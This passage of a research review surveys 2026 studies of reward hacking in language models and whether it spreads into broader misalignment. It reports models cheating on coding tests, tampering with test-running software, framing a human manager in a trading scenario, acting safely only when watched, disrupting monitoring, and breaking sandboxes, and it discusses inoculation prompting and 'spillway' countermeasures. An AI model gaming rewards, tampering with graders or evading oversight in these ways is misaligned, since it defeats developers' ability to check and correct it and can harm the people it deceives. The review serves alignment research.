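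The resulting misalignment was uneven. The institute's overall score is an average over six tests, and the worst runs with hints scored only about 4% to 6%. The Olmo models trained on documents scored between 5.7% and 12.8%, but nearly 11 of the 12.8 points came from one test. In that test, the model is a trading assistant whose role will expand if the firm catches one more human manager breaking the rules. It framed someone in 65% of attempts.

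Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov (2026) found even less spread. They trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a more varied set of coding tasks and let the models discover the exploits themselves. Both learned to cheat, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so. When the researchers made some tests hard to tamper with, it learned to tamper with the software that ran them.

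Both models also cheated more on some tasks that they hadn't trained on. One task tested whether a model would speed up a calculation by using more processors than it was allowed. The trained model instead did much of the work before the timer started. But in a maze task, the models rarely searched the computer for the file that calculated their reward, although they found a way to exploit it when they did.

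The two models scored about zero on MacDiarmid's six misalignment tests, except on one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training as well. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, but not a general drive for reward. The maze result supports this, since a model with a strong drive for reward would have had good reason to search.

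*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports similarly limited transfer. It tested models in four "vulnerability games", each with a different loophole. Models could exploit these by behaving safely only when they seemed to be in a test, copying text to score well on an automatic metric, overstating how likely their answers were to be correct, or altering a score they had access to. The models often found the loopholes, and what they learned carried over to other games in "structured but limited ways" and also passed to other models that imitated them. In several cases, an exploit was harder to remove when a model had learned it by reinforcement learning rather than by imitation.

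| Researchers | Models | How the models learned to cheat | What spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | An Anthropic model | Reinforcement learning on the company's coding tasks, after documents or hints | Broad misalignment |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Reinforcement learning on 103 impossible coding problems, with hints | Broad misalignment |
| Taylor and colleagues | Several | Imitating examples of cheating, many unrelated to code | Cheating on new tasks, and broad misalignment in some models |
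| UK AI Security Institute | Olmo 3 and gpt-oss, two sizes of each | Reinforcement learning on contest problems, after documents or hints | Inconsistent misalignment, mostly on two tests |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 | Reinforcement learning on varied coding tasks, without documents or hints | Cheating on some new tasks, but almost no broad misalignment |

OpenAI's o3 run suggests that a model can also become more interested in what its grader rewards without becoming broadly misaligned. The grader gap grew during training, but when OpenAI tried two of MacDiarmid's tests, it found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. The model had rarely succeeded in hacking its training tasks, so this is not a direct comparison with models that cheated constantly.

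### Why do the results differ?

One explanation is the choice of base model. In the cleanest comparison, *Investigating reward hacking*, the research organisation EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 13 types of coding exploit and tested them on 13 others. After the same training, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 were about equally able to cheat, each finding about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look for them. But gpt-oss was much more likely to cheat without being asked, using exploits in about 25% of cases, compared with fewer than 5% for Qwen.

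This can't explain everything. Yudelson and Ivanov found that both of their models became broadly misaligned when trained on examples of insecure code, the method first used to produce emergent misalignment. Olmo seems less susceptible in general, though. When the UK institute trained the 32-billion-parameter version on insecure code, its misalignment score rose by only about 4 percentage points. The low scores in the reward-hacking runs may therefore be partly because this model changes little under any such training.

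The spread may depend more on what a model has read about cheating. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about reward hacking teach the model to treat it as a single trait, one the model may already associate with malice. Learning to cheat would then make the model more like the kind of AI it associates with cheating. A model that finds tricks on its own might treat them only as ways to pass tests.

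Documents aren't essential, because MacDiarmid's model and Llama both became misaligned with only hints in the prompt. But hints also tell the model that it is cheating. Jose and Stastny showed that documents can determine what spreads. They trained Llama on about 19,000 invented documents saying that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. When this model later learned to cheat, it judged actions that way much more often in its answers to ethical questions. Neither reading the documents nor learning to cheat had this effect alone. This is good evidence that the same rewards on the same tasks can have different side effects, depending on what the model believed beforehand.

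*Physics of RL* argues that more kinds of task should favour a general habit of thinking about reward, yet the models with the most varied exploits showed the least misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov raise the possibility that a model with two or three exploits that always work comes to think of itself as a cheat, whereas one with many exploits learns when each is useful. They admit that this is hard to distinguish from too little training. Almost all of their tasks were also software engineering, so even a large number of exploits may have provided less of the relevant variety than a smaller number spread across different kinds of work.

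Too little training may explain the weak reward-seeking, since Yudelson and Ivanov had trouble training Kimi and think a longer or better-tuned run might have produced a more consistent drive. It is a poor explanation for the lack of broad misalignment, because Llama became broadly misaligned after only 24 training steps.

More training on the same tasks would not necessarily help either. Jose and Stastny's training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. Once the model cheats successfully in every attempt, all the attempts earn the same reward and the model stops changing. Llama's misalignment levelled off at this point. So once a model has maximised a reward, further training on that reward puts almost no pressure on its motives.

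The tests may also miss some of the effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the researchers asked it to format its answers like code, the rate was 25%. The rate with code formatting was still 22% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

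In another of their experiments, 20% of the training data consisted of poisonous fish recipes and the rest of harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 9% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip. These models had learned from harmful examples and not from reward hacking, but a model that cheats at code could also show misalignment only in contexts that resemble its training. Yudelson and Ivanov's near-zero scores therefore make it unlikely that the models they tested had become misaligned in general, but don't prove that nothing had spread.

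### Changing the lesson without changing the reward

Inoculation prompting is a problem for the idea that reward alone determines what a model learns. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for cheating on a test. If the prompt forbids cheating, the model earns its reward by disobeying, so training may make it more willing to disobey. If the prompt says that cheating is fine here, the model can cheat and earn the same reward without disobeying. The model may therefore learn different things from the same task, action and reward.

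Jose and Stastny saw this effect in Llama. Models trained with a prompt that described reward hacking as acceptable learned to cheat but ended up about as well behaved as models that never cheated. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling their model not to cheat. It took longer to start cheating but became more misaligned once it did.

Inoculation can also reduce the cheating itself. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model, Qwen 2, on solutions that passed only the one test in the prompt. They added an instruction asking for such solutions during training and removed it for testing. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than before training, although it had seen no correct ones in training. It had apparently learned to write code and follow instructions, but to cheat only when asked.

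They suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the bad behaviour in the model before training. In four of five cases, instructions that did this more strongly also tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Small differences in wording could still matter. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

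The method has failed in other settings. When the UK institute tried it on the smaller Olmo model, misalignment on the two most revealing tests was highest with the prompts meant to prevent it, though there was only one run per prompt. Jose trained models on subtler hacks, such as a plausible-looking solution that falls back on memorised answers when it fails. Simple prompts did not help, but a long one adapted from the instructions used to create the dataset did. Jose thinks the short prompts didn't specify the excused behaviour precisely enough. A reader pointed out that the long prompt might instead have made the model learn less of everything.

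An inoculated model may also keep the bad behaviour it learned and show it only when the prompt triggers it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that telling an inoculated model "You are evil" easily brought the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts could do the same if they resembled the inoculation prompt, even if they meant the opposite. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the model trained on its own answers or wrote out its reasoning, as it does in reinforcement learning.

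Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, suggest that some of the apparent benefit of inoculation prompting comes merely from using different prompts in training and testing, which would make a model carry over less of everything it learned, good or bad. When they varied the wording of the inoculation prompt during training, more of the wanted behaviour carried over to the test, but so did more of the unwanted behaviour.

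Developers might prefer to inoculate a model in advance, so that nobody has to control the prompts in later training. Jose and Stastny tried this by training Llama on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But when it then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their misalignment scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

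Some of that difference was there before the model learned to cheat, because the documents alone had made it more willing to disrupt monitoring. Jose and Stastny think documents can create a new association, such as the one between cheating and judging by consequences, more easily than they can break the existing one between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model, and larger or better-designed sets of documents might have a larger effect. But their result shows that a model's stated opinion of cheating is a poor predictor of how learning to cheat will affect its other behaviour.

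### A small amount of good behaviour

If bad habits can spread from one kind of task to others, good ones might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement-learning mixture with difficult conversations and rewarded the model for qualities like honesty, caution and openness to correction. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the normal mixture alone.

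The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations not used in training, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and scores on three evaluations got significantly worse. In a stricter test, a model whose added conversations were all about health still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding the cheat rose from 14% to 40%, a large gain that still leaves a lot of cheating.

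Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for being generally helpful and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial behaviour improved significantly on seven. The tasks were the same and only 5% of the rewards differed, so the change in reward must explain the difference.

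The change in reward clearly changed the model's behaviour on tasks far from those where it earned the reward. This doesn't show that the model acquired good values, because a reward-seeker that learned that its graders like honesty would also become more honest on most tests, as the o3 checkpoints did in the broken-promise experiment.

The training may also make harmful behaviour learned later less likely to spread. After Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their model to give bad medical advice, its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had received none of this reinforcement learning. However, the comparison can't show whether rewarding good behaviour protected the first model, because ordinary reinforcement learning might have done the same.

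### A safer kind of reward-seeking

Developers probably can't remove every fault in the reward. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes deciding in advance what a model should learn from exploiting the faults that remain. Developers would give the model a fairly harmless motivation to score well on its current task, and hope that whenever the model cheats, training strengthens this motivation instead of a desire for power. This motivation is the "spillway", named after the channel that carries away floodwater that might otherwise break a dam.

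The model should care about its score but have no interest in taking control of how scores are recorded. It should also believe what its developers say about scoring. After training, they could truthfully promise it full marks whatever it does. Cheating would then gain it nothing, and its other motives, such as wanting to help the user, could guide its behaviour. Developers could combine a spillway, which changes what the model wants before it starts learning to cheat, with inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions it sees while it learns.

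Promising full marks would not stop a model that cheats out of habit. If it always tries the same trick when a test looks difficult, without thinking about its score, it has no desire for a high score that the promise could satisfy. Yudelson and Ivanov's toolkit of tricks looks rather like this kind of habit. Redwood Research also acknowledges that the model might tie its new abilities to scoring well and stop trying hard once its score is guaranteed, or that the desire to score well might displace the better motives that are supposed to take over.

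Redwood Research suggests several ways to instil the wish, including invented documents and a written specification of the model's character. *Shallow Beliefs* gives reason to be wary of documents, because Llama learned from them to speak well of reward hacking but still became worse when it practised it. Llama did, however, readily pick up a new association with cheating. A spillway would need to attach cheating to a harmless motive and also detach it from the harmful motives the model already associates with it.

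The proposal assumes that developers can influence what kind of reward-seeker they get. If strong training on reward always led to the same motivation, that motivation would eventually replace the wish to score well that developers had chosen.

### Are these models too weak to test the irrelevance claim?

Someone who accepts the irrelevance claim can reply that the claim is about much stronger systems. Testing a model that never thinks to look for the reward file can't show what happens when a model always looks. Yudelson and Ivanov accept part of this. A general interest in reward would have helped their models get more of it in training, so they think the failure to acquire one may partly reflect limited ability. They had also slightly penalised long answers, which may have discouraged the models from exploring. They describe their results as almost no evidence against the possibility that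 reward hacking will lead to misalignment in future.

In a comment under *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, a researcher guesses that the convergence has already begun, with motives centred on reward now overpowering the differences in character training "across all models". The researcher expects those differences to matter in many other areas, so the claimed convergence covers only one part of a model's behaviour.

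The reply is fair, but it should include what evidence would count against it. More cheating in stronger models wouldn't be enough to support it. Suppose researchers train small models on either coding or medical advice, then test them on an unrelated task. The coding models cheat 60% of the time and the medical models 20%. If large models trained the same way cheat 90% and 85% of the time, the choice of training tasks has almost stopped mattering. If they cheat 90% and 50% of the time, both groups cheat more, but the gap is still 40 points, so the training tasks matter as much as before.

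If the irrelevance claim is true, the gap between differently trained models should shrink as they become more capable, and inoculation prompts and small amounts of beneficial training should have less effect. When a familiar exploit fails, stronger models should keep looking for another, whatever they were trained on. A convincing test of these predictions would have to separate willingness to cheat from ability, as EleutherAI did by testing models with and without a request to look for exploits. Otherwise two models might look alike only because both had become able to find the exploit.

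No one has published a trend like this, and the few scattered comparisons don't point towards it. In the UK institute's document-trained runs, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo models had misalignment scores of 12.8% and 10.0%, and the 32-billion-parameter models 6.3% and 5.7%. Sandbox violations fell from 39% of test scenarios for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to 3.1% for its successor, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Successive releases differ in training as well as capability, so this fall doesn't isolate the effect of capability. It does suggest that developers can still change a very capable model's behaviour by changing its training.
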